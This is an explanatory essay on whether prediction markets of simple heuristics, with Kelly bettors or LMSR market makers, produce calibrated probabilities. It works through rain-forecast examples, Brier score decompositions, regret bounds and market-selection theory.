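# Do markets of heuristics give learning systems calibrated beliefs?

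## What would it mean for a market of heuristics to be calibrated?

A market of heuristics is a forecasting system in which many simple predictors bet against one another. Each heuristic is a rule that issues probabilities and has some money to bet. Heuristics that bet well grow richer, which gives them more influence on the price at which they all trade. The price serves as the system's probability: if a claim that pays a dollar if it rains tomorrow trades at 70 cents, the system gives rain a 70% chance. Economists have long studied such markets among people, and computer scientists later adapted the design for learning algorithms, where the traders are programs and the money is a number in memory. In both settings, the price is useful as a probability only if it is dependably related to what happens. The simplest such relation is calibration, which here means that it rains on about 70%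 of the days when the price is 70 cents.

Suppose a system must forecast each evening whether it will rain tomorrow in a town where it rains on half the days. The system has three crude rules. The almanac rule always gives a 50% chance of rain. The persistence rule gives 70% after a wet day and 30% after a dry one. The barometer rule gives 90% when air pressure is falling and 30% otherwise. Each rule starts with $100 to bet. The hope is that betting will combine the three into forecasts at least as good as those of the best single rule.

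### Where the idea came from

The economist Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy depends on exists only in scattered, often contradictory pieces, and that prices carry it between people who never meet. In his example, tin becomes scarce and its users economise because the price has risen, though hardly any of them need to know why.

That explains how information might get into a price, but not why good information should outweigh bad. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that the market keeps the firms that make profits, whatever reasoning led them there, though he left a good deal of room for luck. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, with filling stations on only one road. An observer who knew about the stations could predict where the traffic would continue,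 though no traveller had planned anything. Milton Friedman made a similar argument in 1953, and in 1964 the economist Paul Cootner applied the idea to forecasts. He argued that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would carry more weight and the price would move towards the true value. Blume and Easley (2008), who trace this history in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call the general claim the market selection hypothesis and remark that economists long believed it "without any apparent justification".

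Robin Hanson turned the argument into a proposal for deliberately producing probabilities. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he suggested that scientists bet money on disputed questions so that the odds would form a visible consensus. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), he described an automated market maker, which is software that always quotes a price, so one person can trade when nobody else is around. Later papers studied markets without people. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock analysed a betting market as a learning algorithm in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012). Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues used similar prices in *Logical Induction* (2016) to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted.

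### Contracts, prices and coherence

The heuristics trade a contract that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry, so its price lies between $0 and $1. Suppose the price is 70 cents and air pressure is falling. The contract is worth 90 cents according to the barometer rule's forecast and 50 cents according to the almanac rule's, so the barometer rule buys and the almanac rule sells. The price moves until buy orders and sell orders match.

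Prices are coherent when they obey the laws of probability, which leaves traders no certain profit. Suppose the rain contract costs 70 cents and a second contract, which pays $1 if it stays dry, costs 40 cents. These prices are incoherent because a trader who sells one of each takes in $1.10, owes exactly $1 tomorrow whatever the weather, and keeps 10 cents. Coherent prices can still be badly calibrated. A system in the Sahara that priced rain at 90 cents and dry weather at 10 cents every day would be coherent, even though it rarely rains there.

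### Calibration

By the standard definition, given in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), a forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events assigned a 30% probability happen in the long run, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. In a market of heuristics, the prices serve as the probabilities. If the rain contract cost 70 cents on 200 evenings and rain followed on 140 of them, the system is calibrated at that price. If rain followed on only 110, the price overstated rain by 15 percentage points. The test requires only a list of prices and outcomes, not the "true" chance of rain on a particular Tuesday, which Dawid doubted anyone could determine.

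Real markets are calibrated in some areas and not in others. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) estimated from trades on the American exchange Kalshi that contracts priced at 75 cents paid out about 89% of the time in politics and 69% of the time in weather.

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. The theorem only describes what the forecaster expects, and the forecaster may still turn out to be miscalibrated. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence, because no realistic forecaster is that certain of being calibrated.

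A forecaster can also be calibrated and nearly useless. The almanac rule gives 50% every day and it rains on half the days, so the rule passes, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to hang out the washing. A finer test can sometimes expose such a rule. If wet days come in runs, it rains on more than half of the days that follow a wet day, so checking only those days shows that 50% is too low. Dawid gives a version of this in which the forecaster quotes the frequency of rain so far. That forecaster passes the ordinary test whenever the frequency settles down, but fails the days-after-rain test if the chance of rain depends on the previous day's weather. Calibration is therefore always relative to some collection of days, and the usual choice, all the days with the same price, makes the test easy to pass.

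### Scores for accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires a score that rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and dry weather as 0. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it does not. Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it does not. Lower is better on both, and under both a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives rain a 0% chance and it rains, the Brier score is 1 and the log loss is infinite, much as a trader who bets everything on dry weather is ruined if it rains.

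In a simulation, the programmer sets the true chance of rain, so we can calculate the expected extra log loss from using a belief in place of the true probabilities. This quantity, called relative entropy, is zero only when the belief is correct. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who uses 70% has an average log loss of 0.611 a day, and one who uses 50% averages 0.693. The relative entropy is the difference, 0.082.

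### Murphy's split, on ten forecasts

*A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (Murphy, 1973) divides the Brier score so that calibration is measured separately from the ability to distinguish days when an event is more likely from days when it is less likely. Here is the barometer rule's record over ten days.

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
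| 30% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The Brier score for these days is 0.17. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes Murphy's result as follows (with slightly different symbols):

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − pₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N)(fₖ − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

The sums run over the distinct forecasts pₖ, where nₖ is the number of days with forecast pₖ and fₖ is the frequency of rain on those days. N is the total number of days, and f is the frequency of rain over all of them, which is 50% here.

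Reliability is a penalty, despite its name. It measures how far each forecast is from the frequency that followed it, and it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The barometer rule is off by 0.1 in both rows, so its penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in the rows are from the overall frequency, and it is subtracted because higher is better. Both rows are 0.3 away from 50%, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty depends only on the weather and is 0.25. The total is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17, as expected.

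Siegert's derivation makes the terms easier to remember because it needs only three Brier scores. The original rule scores 0.17 and the almanac rule scores 0.25. A corrected version of the original rule, which gives 80% and 20% instead of 90% and 30%, scores 0.16. Reliability is the improvement from the correction, 0.17 − 0.16. Resolution is the corrected rule's improvement over the almanac rule, 0.25 − 0.16. Uncertainty is the almanac rule's score. The same method works for log loss.

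The almanac rule is perfectly calibrated, with a reliability penalty of zero, but its resolution is also zero, so it is uninformative. The barometer rule is miscalibrated but forecasts much better. According to *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast beats the base rate when its resolution exceeds its reliability penalty.

Poor reliability is also easier to repair than poor resolution. Zhu and Ebert, writing for weather forecasters, say that statistical correction can always fix reliability but can never improve resolution. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) showed that forecasts can be corrected as they arrive, using only past data. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast lowers the Brier score in the long run by at least the whole reliability penalty, whatever the weather does. They conclude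 that the Brier score is a better test of experts than calibration alone. A market price with good resolution but poor calibration is therefore a fairly mild problem, at least for a user who keeps records. A calibrated price with no resolution is worse, because correcting it can't make it more informative.

The ten days also illustrate regret, which is a forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of some chosen comparison. The barometer rule's log loss adds up to 5.35. A system that quoted 50 cents every evening would have a total of 6.93, so its regret against the barometer rule would be 1.58, even though it was perfectly calibrated. Theorists usually want regret to grow more slowly than the number of days, because the average daily gap then shrinks to zero.

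### Three claims about markets

Arguments that markets produce good probabilities tend to run three claims together:

1. Wealth flows to the most accurate trader.
2. The price is as accurate as the best trader.
3. The price is calibrated.

Cootner's argument passes from wealth to accuracy in two sentences, and readers of market odds often go on to calibration without noticing the step.

An example adapted from Foster and Hart shows where the reasoning can fail. Rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one. One rule gives rain 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, so it separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly, but its probabilities are wrong. It trades in a market against the almanac rule, which gives rain 50% every day. Both start with equal money and use Kelly betting, which means staking wealth to maximise its expected logarithm. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that the price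 in such a market is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by wealth, and that each trader's wealth changes in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. The ratio of the 75/25 rule's wealth to the almanac rule's therefore grows by a factor of 1.5 every day, and after ten days the 75/25 rule holds 98% of the money.

Wealth has gone to the more accurate trader, and the price now almost equals that trader's forecast. The market's total regret never exceeds 0.69, however long it runs. Yet it rains every time the price is near 75 cents. More days of trading will not fix this, because neither trader ever gives rain on an odd day more than a 75% chance.

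Other arrangements, with the same alternating weather, make each claim true by itself:

- **Only wealth moves correctly.** A bookmaker buys and sells at 60 cents every day, one contract per trader. One rule predicts the alternation perfectly and earns 40 cents on each wet day and 60 cents on each dry one. A second rule gives 60% every day and never trades. The perfect rule's share of the wealth climbs towards 100%, and the price stays at 60 cents, neither accurate nor calibrated.
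- **Only accuracy holds.** The traders are the almanac rule and the 75/25 rule. The bookmaker copies the 75/25 rule's forecasts as its prices and refunds every trader's losses overnight. The price exactly matches the best trader. That trader has no reason to bet at its own odds, the almanac rule gets its money back each night, and the shares of wealth never change. The price is as miscalibrated as before.
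- **Only calibration holds.** The almanac rule posts the only orders, at 50 cents, while a rule that predicts the alternation perfectly places no bets. The price is calibrated. No money moves, and the price is far less accurate than the trader who stayed out.

These toy cases are plausible. Exchanges do cap positions, and a designer might refund failing heuristics to keep a varied pool. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others, so each needs its own test, starting with how the bets produce a price.

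## How does betting turn many heuristics into one probability?

Heuristics can trade directly with one another at the price that balances their orders, or take turns trading with a software market maker. Either way, their bets produce a single probability. Each heuristic's influence on that probability depends on the arrangement, and is easiest to calculate when the heuristics trade directly and all use Kelly betting.

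### The price as a weighted average

Suppose a heuristic gives rain a probability p, has wealth w and faces a price of m. If it buys q contracts, its wealth becomes w + (1 − m)q when it rains and w − mq when it stays dry. Setting the derivative of the expected logarithm of wealth to zero gives a Kelly bettor's choice of q:

q = w(p − m) / [m(1 − m)]

The heuristic buys if its probability is above the price and sells if it is below, in which case q is negative. It trades more when it is richer or when it disagrees more with the price. Every purchase needs a matching sale, so the q's must sum to zero. They all share the factor m(1 − m), which cancels. If w₁, w₂ and so on are shares of the total wealth, this leaves:

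m = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

This is the wealth-weighted average that Beygelzimer and colleagues derived. They assume each trader ignores its own effect on the price. People in a small market might not ignore it, but a designer can program heuristics to do so.

Putting q back into the two outcomes shows what happens to a trader's wealth overnight:

wealth after rain = w × p/m

wealth after a dry day = w × (1 − p)/(1 − m)

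A trader gains exactly when it gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the price implied. For example, a rule that always gives rain an 80% chance bets against the almanac rule, which gives it 50%, and each starts with $100. The price is 65 cents. The 80% rule buys about 66 contracts from the almanac rule, staking $42.86 against the almanac rule's $23.08. If it rains, the 80% rule has $123.08, or 61.5% of the money, and the almanac rule has the other 38.5%. The next day's price is 0.615 × 0.8 + 0.385 × 0.5, or about 68.5 cents.

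Bayes' rule gives the same numbers. Suppose a statistician thinks the chance of rain is either 80% or 50% and considers the two equally likely. Her forecast is 65%, and after a wet day her probability for the 80% hypothesis rises to 0.5 × 0.8/0.65, or about 0.615. In the market, each rule's share of the wealth corresponds to her prior probability for that rule's hypothesis. The price moves as her forecast would, even though neither rule changes its own forecast.

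In a simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 Kelly bettors equal wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1, then had them bet for 150 rounds on an event with a true chance of 50%. The price closely tracked the frequency of the event so far. After 15 rounds, the event had happened ten times, and the bettors with beliefs near two thirds were the richest. The distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the distribution Bayes' rule gives when every possible frequency starts out equally likely. This market becomes calibrated because, with 100 scattered beliefs, at least one is nearly always close to the truth.

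All of this depends on how the traders bet. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues point out that if traders maximise expected profit and ignore risk, the price is a quantile of their beliefs and can be far from the average. When traders use different strategies, according to Beygelzimer and colleagues, a Kelly bettor will accumulate wealth faster than any other kind of bettor whose forecasts are no better than its own. But it may also outgrow a bettor that forecasts better and sizes its bets poorly, which can make the price worse. They suggest offering Kelly betting as an explicit option in prediction markets. The designer of a market of programs can make it compulsory.

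### How far the price can fall behind the best trader

The wealth formula leads almost immediately to a guarantee on accuracy. Each day, a trader's share of the wealth changes by the ratio of two probabilities for what happened, the trader's own and the market's. Over many days these ratios multiply. Log loss is minus the logarithm of such a probability, so if L is the market's total log loss and Lᵢ is trader i's, the trader's final share is:

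final share of i = wᵢ × exp(L − Lᵢ)

where wᵢ is now the starting share. No trader can own more than the whole market, so the right-hand side is at most 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ)

The proof makes no assumption about the weather, so the bound would hold even if an adversary picked each day's outcome after seeing the price. With 1,000 heuristics and equal starting wealth, the market's total log loss exceeds the best heuristic's by at most ln 1,000, or 6.9, however long trading lasts. Over 1,000 days, that averages less than 0.007 a day. A million heuristics would only double the bound, so a designer can include many bad heuristics for the sake of a few good ones with little added loss. A designer who trusts some heuristics more can also give them a larger share of the starting wealth, which tightens the bound relative to those heuristics.

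### Low regret with a badly wrong price

The guarantee compares the market only with its own traders, so it allows a miscalibrated price like the one the 75/25 rule produced. In that market, the price moved towards the truth as the better rule grew richer, but a price can also move away from the truth.

Suppose it rains on 60% of days, independently, and the market has only two Kelly bettors with equal wealth. One always gives rain 30% and the other always gives 90%. Both are 30 points from the truth, but log loss does not treat them alike. The relative entropies are:

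30% rule: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.7) = 0.192

90% rule: 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.311

The 90% rule loses more because its forecast is more extreme. On a wet day its wealth triples relative to the 30% rule's, but on a dry day it shrinks sevenfold, and 40% of days are dry. After 100 days, 60 of them wet, the 30% rule has about 150,000 times as much wealth as the 90% rule. Kets and colleagues proved the general result using the law of large numbers. Among Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, the one with the lowest relative entropy ends up with all the wealth, with probability one, and the price converges to its belief.

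So the price settles at 30 cents in a town where it rains on 60% of days. The price was calibrated on the first day, at 60 cents, when the two rules had equal money. Trading then moved it 30 points away from the true frequency without breaking the regret bound.

A change of a few points in the frequency of rain can also move the long-run price by 60 cents. The 30% rule wins only while the true frequency is below about 64%. Above that, the 90% rule ends up with all the money and the price settles at 90 cents instead of 30, because the long-run price in this kind of market matches one trader's estimate and can't settle between two estimates.

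### Traders who partly defer to the price

Many gamblers think full Kelly stakes are too risky and bet only a fraction of them, a practice known as fractional Kelly betting. Beygelzimer and colleagues found that this amounts to a change of belief. A trader who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly amount bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose probability is:

λp + (1 − λ)m

The trader averages its own opinion with the price, giving its own opinion weight λ. At λ = 1 it ignores the price, and at λ = 0 it accepts the price and never trades. If every trader uses the same λ, the market price is still the wealth-weighted average of their original beliefs. If λ differs between traders, each trader's weight is its wealth times its λ.

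In the rain market, this small change can keep both rules from going broke. Let λ be 0.2, and suppose the 30% rule has nearly all the money, so the price is near 30 cents. The 90% rule now bets as if the chance of rain were 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30%, or 42%. That is much closer to the truth than 30%, so the 90% rule gains money and pushes the price up. If the 90% rule had nearly all the money instead, the 30% rule would bet as if the chance were 78%, and it would gain money. Whichever rule is nearly broke has the better effective forecast, because its own forecast is averaged with a price set by a rule that errs in the opposite direction.

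*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2020) studies this effect in a wider class of economies, with traders who mix a fixed personal forecast with the market's consensus. In one example, the true chance is 50%, one trader believes 40% and the other 70%. If both ignore the consensus, the 40% trader takes over the market. If both give their own forecast a weight of only 0.2, both survive and the consensus is more accurate than either forecast alone. As the weight shrinks to 0.05 and then 0.001, the price is close to 50% more and more of the time. Dindo and Massari prove that the price's average relative entropy goes to zero in the limit, provided the truth lies between the beliefs of traders who defer in this way. This condition is essential because, if the only beliefs in the rain market were 30% and 50%, no amount of deference could raise the price above 50 cents.

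It is less clear how close the price gets to the truth at realistic values of λ. Kets and colleagues simulated traders with beliefs of 30% and 80% and a true chance of 60%. With full Kelly betting, the 80% trader won and the price went to 80 cents. With λ at 0.01, both survived and the average price appeared to equal the true chance. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, reran that experiment a million times for each of several true chances. For many of them, they found a small but persistent gap between the average price and the true chance. They confirmed that the gap disappears as λ goes to zero, but it was much larger at a half and a quarter, the fractions that practitioners consider realistic. They also showed that while both traders survive, the price never settles and keeps moving over the whole range between their beliefs.

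In the rain market the true chance of rain is 60% every day, so it rains on 60% of days whether the price is 45 cents or 75 cents. A price that averages 60 cents is therefore still miscalibrated whenever it differs from 60. The size of the daily moves depends on λ. Starting from 60 cents, the price in a full Kelly market rises to 75 cents after a wet day and falls to 37.5 cents after a dry one. With λ at 0.2 it rises to 63 cents or falls to 55.5 cents, and with λ at 0.01 it barely moves.

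Bottazzi and Giachini object that a λ of 0.01 implies far more risk aversion than experiments find in people. This is a good objection to the theory as an account of human markets, but a weak one for a market of programs, where the designer sets λ. A small λ does make such a market learn more slowly, because each trader's wealth responds less to each outcome. The proof of the regret bound still works, but it gives ln(1/wᵢ)/λ instead of ln(1/wᵢ). At λ = 0.01 the bound is a hundred times looser, and a market that starts at a wrong probability may take a very long time to correct it.

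Deference also changes how much each past round affects the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with λ at 0.2 and found that the price followed a discounted frequency, in which each round counted 4% less than the one after it. This discounting only adds noise when the true chance is constant, but it might help if the chance were changing.

A trader shouldn't defer completely to the market price either. Bottazzi and Giachini considered a market with two traders, one of which adopts yesterday's price as its whole belief. Today's price is then an average of yesterday's price and the other trader's belief, so it can only move towards that belief, regardless of the weather. The imitator adds no information of its own, even if it started out knowing the truth.

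Ideally, a heuristic would have less influence on questions about which it has little information. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) describes something like this for language models. Each model reports a prediction and a wager, and the system averages the predictions, weighted by the wagers. A model's payout is its wager times its score advantage over a baseline set by the other models, minus a charge that grows with the square of the wager. This charge makes the best wager proportional to the model's expected advantage on that question, whereas an older mechanism encouraged all-or-nothing bets. On question-answering and forecasting tests, the method predicted about as well as centrally trained ways of combining models.

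### A market maker that always quotes a price

A Kelly market needs all its traders present at once so that their orders can balance. Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, lets them arrive one at a time. The market maker sells a contract on each of n possible outcomes and keeps a count of how many it has sold, q₁ to qₙ. It sets charges with a cost function:

C(q) = b ln(exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b))

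A trader who wants to change the counts pays the difference between the new value of C and the old one. The price of a very small purchase of contract i is the slope of the cost function:

priceᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / (exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b))

These prices are always positive and sum to 1, so they are coherent. The number b controls how quickly they move.

In a market on rain or dry weather with b = 100 and nothing sold yet, both prices are 50 cents. A trader who believes the chance of rain is 70% keeps buying rain contracts until the price reaches 70 cents. This takes 84.73 contracts and costs 100 ln(1/0.6), or $51.08. If it rains, the contracts pay $84.73, for a profit of $33.65. That profit equals 100 ln(0.7/0.5), which is b times the reduction in log loss from moving the forecast from 50% to 70%. Under the LMSR, a trader's profit is always b times the improvement in the market's log loss.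 If 70% is correct, the expected profit is b times the relative entropy of 0.0823, or $8.23.

Now a second trader arrives, thinks the chance is only 40%, and moves the price there.

| | Price of rain | Profit if it rains | Profit if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 50¢ to 70¢ | $33.65 | −$51.08 |
| Second trader | 70¢ to 40¢ | −$55.96 | $69.31 |
| Market maker | | $22.31 | −$18.23 |

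The market maker's profit or loss depends only on the opening and closing prices, because each trader in effect settles with the one before. The loss is largest when the outcome that happens has a closing price near $1. If all prices start equal, that loss is b ln n for n outcomes, which is $69.31 here and would be $230.26 with ten outcomes. With a larger b, each trade moves the price less, but the designer could lose more.

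The closing price in the example is the second trader's belief. A trader who cares only about expected profit and has enough money always moves the price to its own belief, so the LMSR does not average beliefs by itself. Averaging has to come from traders who learn from the price, or from budgets and caution that keep traders from moving the price that far. A heuristic that repeatedly makes the forecast worse loses money, so over time its budget limits the damage it can do.

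Much of the cost function's form follows from simple requirements. In *An Optimization-Based Framework for Automated Market-Making*, Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan (2010) require, among other things, that splitting an order not change its cost, that buying a contract never lower its price, and that no trader be able to make a certain profit. They prove that any market maker meeting their conditions must use a convex cost function, and the LMSR is one of many such market makers.

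### Market makers as learning algorithms

A standard problem in machine learning is to combine the advice of N experts without knowing how good they are. In each round, the algorithm assigns a weight to each expert, each expert then receives a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm's loss is the weighted average of those losses. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss per round approaches that of the best expert.

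Putting all the weight on the expert with the lowest total loss so far can fail badly. Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, describe two experts whose losses start at ½ and 0 and then alternate between 0 and 1, so that the current leader always loses the next round. This strategy loses nearly every round, while each expert loses only half of them. The weights need to change more gradually, as a market maker's prices do.

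Chen and Vaughan turn a market maker into a learning algorithm by creating one contract for each expert. After each round, a simulated trader sells each expert's contract in proportion to that expert's loss, and the new prices become the experts' weights for the next round. With the LMSR, an expert's weight falls exponentially with its total loss, which is the same rule that the Weighted Majority algorithm uses.

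The market maker's limited liability then becomes a limit on regret. Let B be the most it can lose and φ a measure of how fast its prices can change. If the simulated trader sells ε contracts per unit of loss, the regret after T rounds is at most:

B/ε + εφT/2

The first term arises because small trades shift weight away from a bad expert slowly, and the second because large trades make the weights fluctuate. The best choice of ε gives a bound of √(2BφT). For the LMSR, B is b ln N and φ is at most 2/b, so b cancels and the bound is 2√(T ln N). With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most about 303, or 0.03 a round. Chen and Vaughan show that every market maker with a convex cost function corresponds to an algorithm of this family. *Efficient market making via convex optimization, and a connection to online learning* (Abernethy, Chen and Vaughan, 2013) develops the parallel within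 a general framework for market design.

The Kelly market's wealth shares are also exponential in total loss, since a trader's share is proportional to wᵢ × exp(−Lᵢ). If the traders start with equal shares, an LMSR with one contract per heuristic would produce the same weights when fed log losses, with ε equal to b. The Kelly market's regret stays below a constant, while the general bound grows with √T. This is because the Kelly market's loss is the log loss of its averaged forecast, which is never more than the average of its traders' log losses and is usually less.

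In Chen and Vaughan's construction, the "experts" correspond to the market's outcomes and the losses correspond to trades, so the theorem describes how the price responds to whatever trades arrive. It does not guarantee that the price in a real LMSR market will approach the true probability. *Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (2014) points out that the analysis does not model the traders themselves. If every heuristic with money to bet puts the chance of rain at 30%, the price will move efficiently to 30%, however often it rains.

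## When do accurate traders end up with the money?

Among Kelly bettors with fixed beliefs, the one whose beliefs have the lowest relative entropy with respect to the true probabilities ends up with all the money. According to the market selection hypothesis, accurate traders should also win out when traders spend some of their winnings, differ in how much they fear risk, or learn as they go.

In 1953, Friedman used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. Tjalling Koopmans replied in 1957 that if selection is the reason for believing this, economists should model selection itself. When economists later modelled selection among traders, they found that accurate traders end up with the money only under fairly specific conditions.

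### Can overconfident traders survive?

In papers published in 1990 and 1991, the economists De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann suggested that "noise traders", who trade on mistaken beliefs, might survive. They reasoned that overconfident traders take more risk, and risky bets can have higher expected returns. But the 1990 paper fixed the number of noise traders in advance, so it could not test whether they survive. The 1991 paper fixed the prices, so its traders were not really betting against one another.

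Blume and Easley object that expected returns are the wrong measure. To adapt their coin-flip example, suppose it rains on 60% of days and a bookmaker pays $2 for every $1 staked on the right outcome. Each day, an accurate trader bets 60% of its money on rain and 40% on dry weather, while an overconfident trader bets 90% on rain and 10% on dry. The overconfident trader's expected wealth grows by 16% a day, against 4% for the accurate one. But its wealth rises by 80% on a wet day and falls by 80% on a dry one. Over a long run with 60% wet days, it shrinks by an average of about 25% a day, while the accurate trader's grows by about 2%.

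De Long and colleagues also argued that bad luck would ruin individual noise traders but not the group, because a few would get rich enough to make up for the rest. Suppose each overconfident trader bets on the weather in its own town. After 100 days, each one's expected wealth is nearly three million times its starting wealth. Most of that expectation comes from histories with about 93 wet days, whose probability is less than one in a trillion. A thousand traders almost certainly won't include one that lucky. Blume and Easley show that the group thrives only if the number of traders goes to infinity before the number of days does. If the group's size is fixed, its share of wealth eventually goes to zero.

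### Complete markets

The main selection theorems assume a complete market, in which traders can bet on every possible state of the world. In the simplest kind, each state has a contract that pays $1 if that state occurs and nothing otherwise. The rain market is complete if it has one contract for rain and another for dry weather.

Traders can also build a bet on one state from other assets. Suppose they can trade a bond that pays $1 in any weather and a contract that pays $1 if it stays dry. Buying the bond and selling the contract amounts to a bet on rain, because it leaves the trader with $1 if it rains and nothing if it doesn't. In general, a market with S states needs S assets, none of whose payoffs can be reproduced by combining the others, and traders must be free to sell as well as buy.

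### The survival index

Traders in economic models usually consume some of their wealth, and the amount depends on the discount factor β, the weight a trader gives to consumption tomorrow relative to today. A trader with logarithmic utility consumes a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each day and bets the rest as a Kelly bettor would. Its wealth therefore changes as in a Kelly market, but is also multiplied by β each day.

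Two traders face the same price, so the price cancels from the ratio of their wealth. If the true chance of rain is r and the traders give it probabilities p₁ and p₂, the logarithm of that ratio grows each day by an average of:

ln β₁ − ln β₂ + r ln(p₁/p₂) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)]

The last two terms equal I₂ − I₁, where I is a trader's relative entropy from the truth. The whole expression is therefore s₁ − s₂, with:

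s = ln β − I

Blume and Easley call s the survival index. By the law of large numbers, a trader vanishes if any other trader has a higher index.

So a patient trader with wrong beliefs can ruin an impatient one with correct beliefs. For example, if it rains on 60% of days, a trader who always puts the chance of rain at 50% and has a discount factor of 0.99 can ruin a trader who correctly says 60% but has a discount factor of 0.96.

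| | Belief | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trader | 60% | −0.0408 | 0 | −0.0408 |
| Patient trader | 50% | −0.0101 | 0.0201 | −0.0302 |

The patient trader loses about 2% a day through bad bets, but the correct trader spends about 3% more of its wealth each day. After 1,000 days, 600 of them wet, the ratio of the patient trader's wealth to the correct trader's has grown about 40,000-fold. The price settles at 50 cents. Any trader with a discount factor of 0.99 and a fixed belief between about 48% and 71% would beat the correct trader here.

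Heuristics are programs, so they do not need to consume anything. If none of them ever withdraws money, every discount factor is 1 and only accuracy matters. But if a designer charged heuristics for computing time, less accurate ones could again end up with the money. An accurate rule that pays 4% of its wealth a day in fees would lose to the 50% rule paying 1%, as in the table.

### Why attitudes to risk can drop out

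The derivation assumed logarithmic utility. In 1992, Blume and Easley studied traders who did not choose their saving rates. They found that with other utility functions, a rational trader with correct beliefs could still vanish, because its attitude to risk might lead it to bet in a way that does not maximise the growth of its wealth. In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni let traders choose how much to save. He proved that if some traders have correct expectations and all traders have the same discount factor, every survivor has correct expectations.

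In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended this to a much wider class of economies with complete markets. They showed that only discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

The argument uses the value each trader places on an extra dollar of consumption. A trader who plans its spending well makes the following quantity proportional to the market price of a dollar after any given history of weather:

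βᵗ × (probability it gave that history) × (value of an extra dollar)

All traders face the same price, so if trader 1 has the higher survival index, an extra dollar becomes more and more valuable to trader 2 relative to trader 1. Trader 1 cannot consume more than the whole economy has, so an extra dollar never becomes worthless to it. Its value to trader 2 must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if trader 2's consumption goes to zero. Risk aversion affects how fast trader 2's consumption falls, but not which trader vanishes. The proof requires total resources to stay within fixed bounds.

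When traders tie for the highest index, the price may not settle. Suppose it rains on half the days, and two equally patient traders put the chance of rain at 40% and 60%. Their relative entropies are the same, so the logarithm of their wealth ratio is a random walk with no drift. Each trader will hold almost all the money at some times and almost none at others, and the price will keep moving between 40 and 60 cents. Blume and Easley show that with four or more states and unequal discount factors, a trader with correct beliefs can tie for the highest index and still vanish.

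### Traders who learn

Traders that learn can start with wrong forecasts and improve. Suppose a Bayesian trader considers three possible chances of rain, 60%, 70% and 80%, and gives each a prior probability of one third. If 70% is correct, the trader's forecasts converge to it exponentially fast. The Bayesian's wealth always equals the combined wealth of three traders that each start with a third of the money and bet on one of the models. The Bayesian therefore always has at least a third of what a trader that knew the truth would have had from the same start, and so survives even against perfectly informed rivals.

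A chance of rain that could be anything from 0% to 100% is harder to learn. With a smooth prior over d unknown numbers, a Bayesian's total log loss after t days exceeds that of someone who knows the truth by about (d/2) ln t. Suppose one Bayesian trader estimates a single chance of rain, and another estimates two, one for days after rain and one for days after dry weather. If yesterday's weather makes no difference, both learn the truth, but the second trader's wealth relative to the first shrinks roughly as 1/√t, which is a factor of around 100 after 10,000 days. Blume and Easley proved that, other things being equal, the market selects for Bayesians with fewer parameters to learn.

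This barely affects the price's accuracy, because by then both traders' forecasts are close to the truth. If yesterday's weather does matter, the simpler trader has the wrong model. It loses by a roughly constant amount every day and soon has almost no money left, so the market favours the simplest model that is correct.

### Low regret can still mean ruin

No-regret algorithms need no prior. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies whether these algorithms survive against Bayesians in a complete market where the same probabilities apply in every round and traders bet all their wealth.

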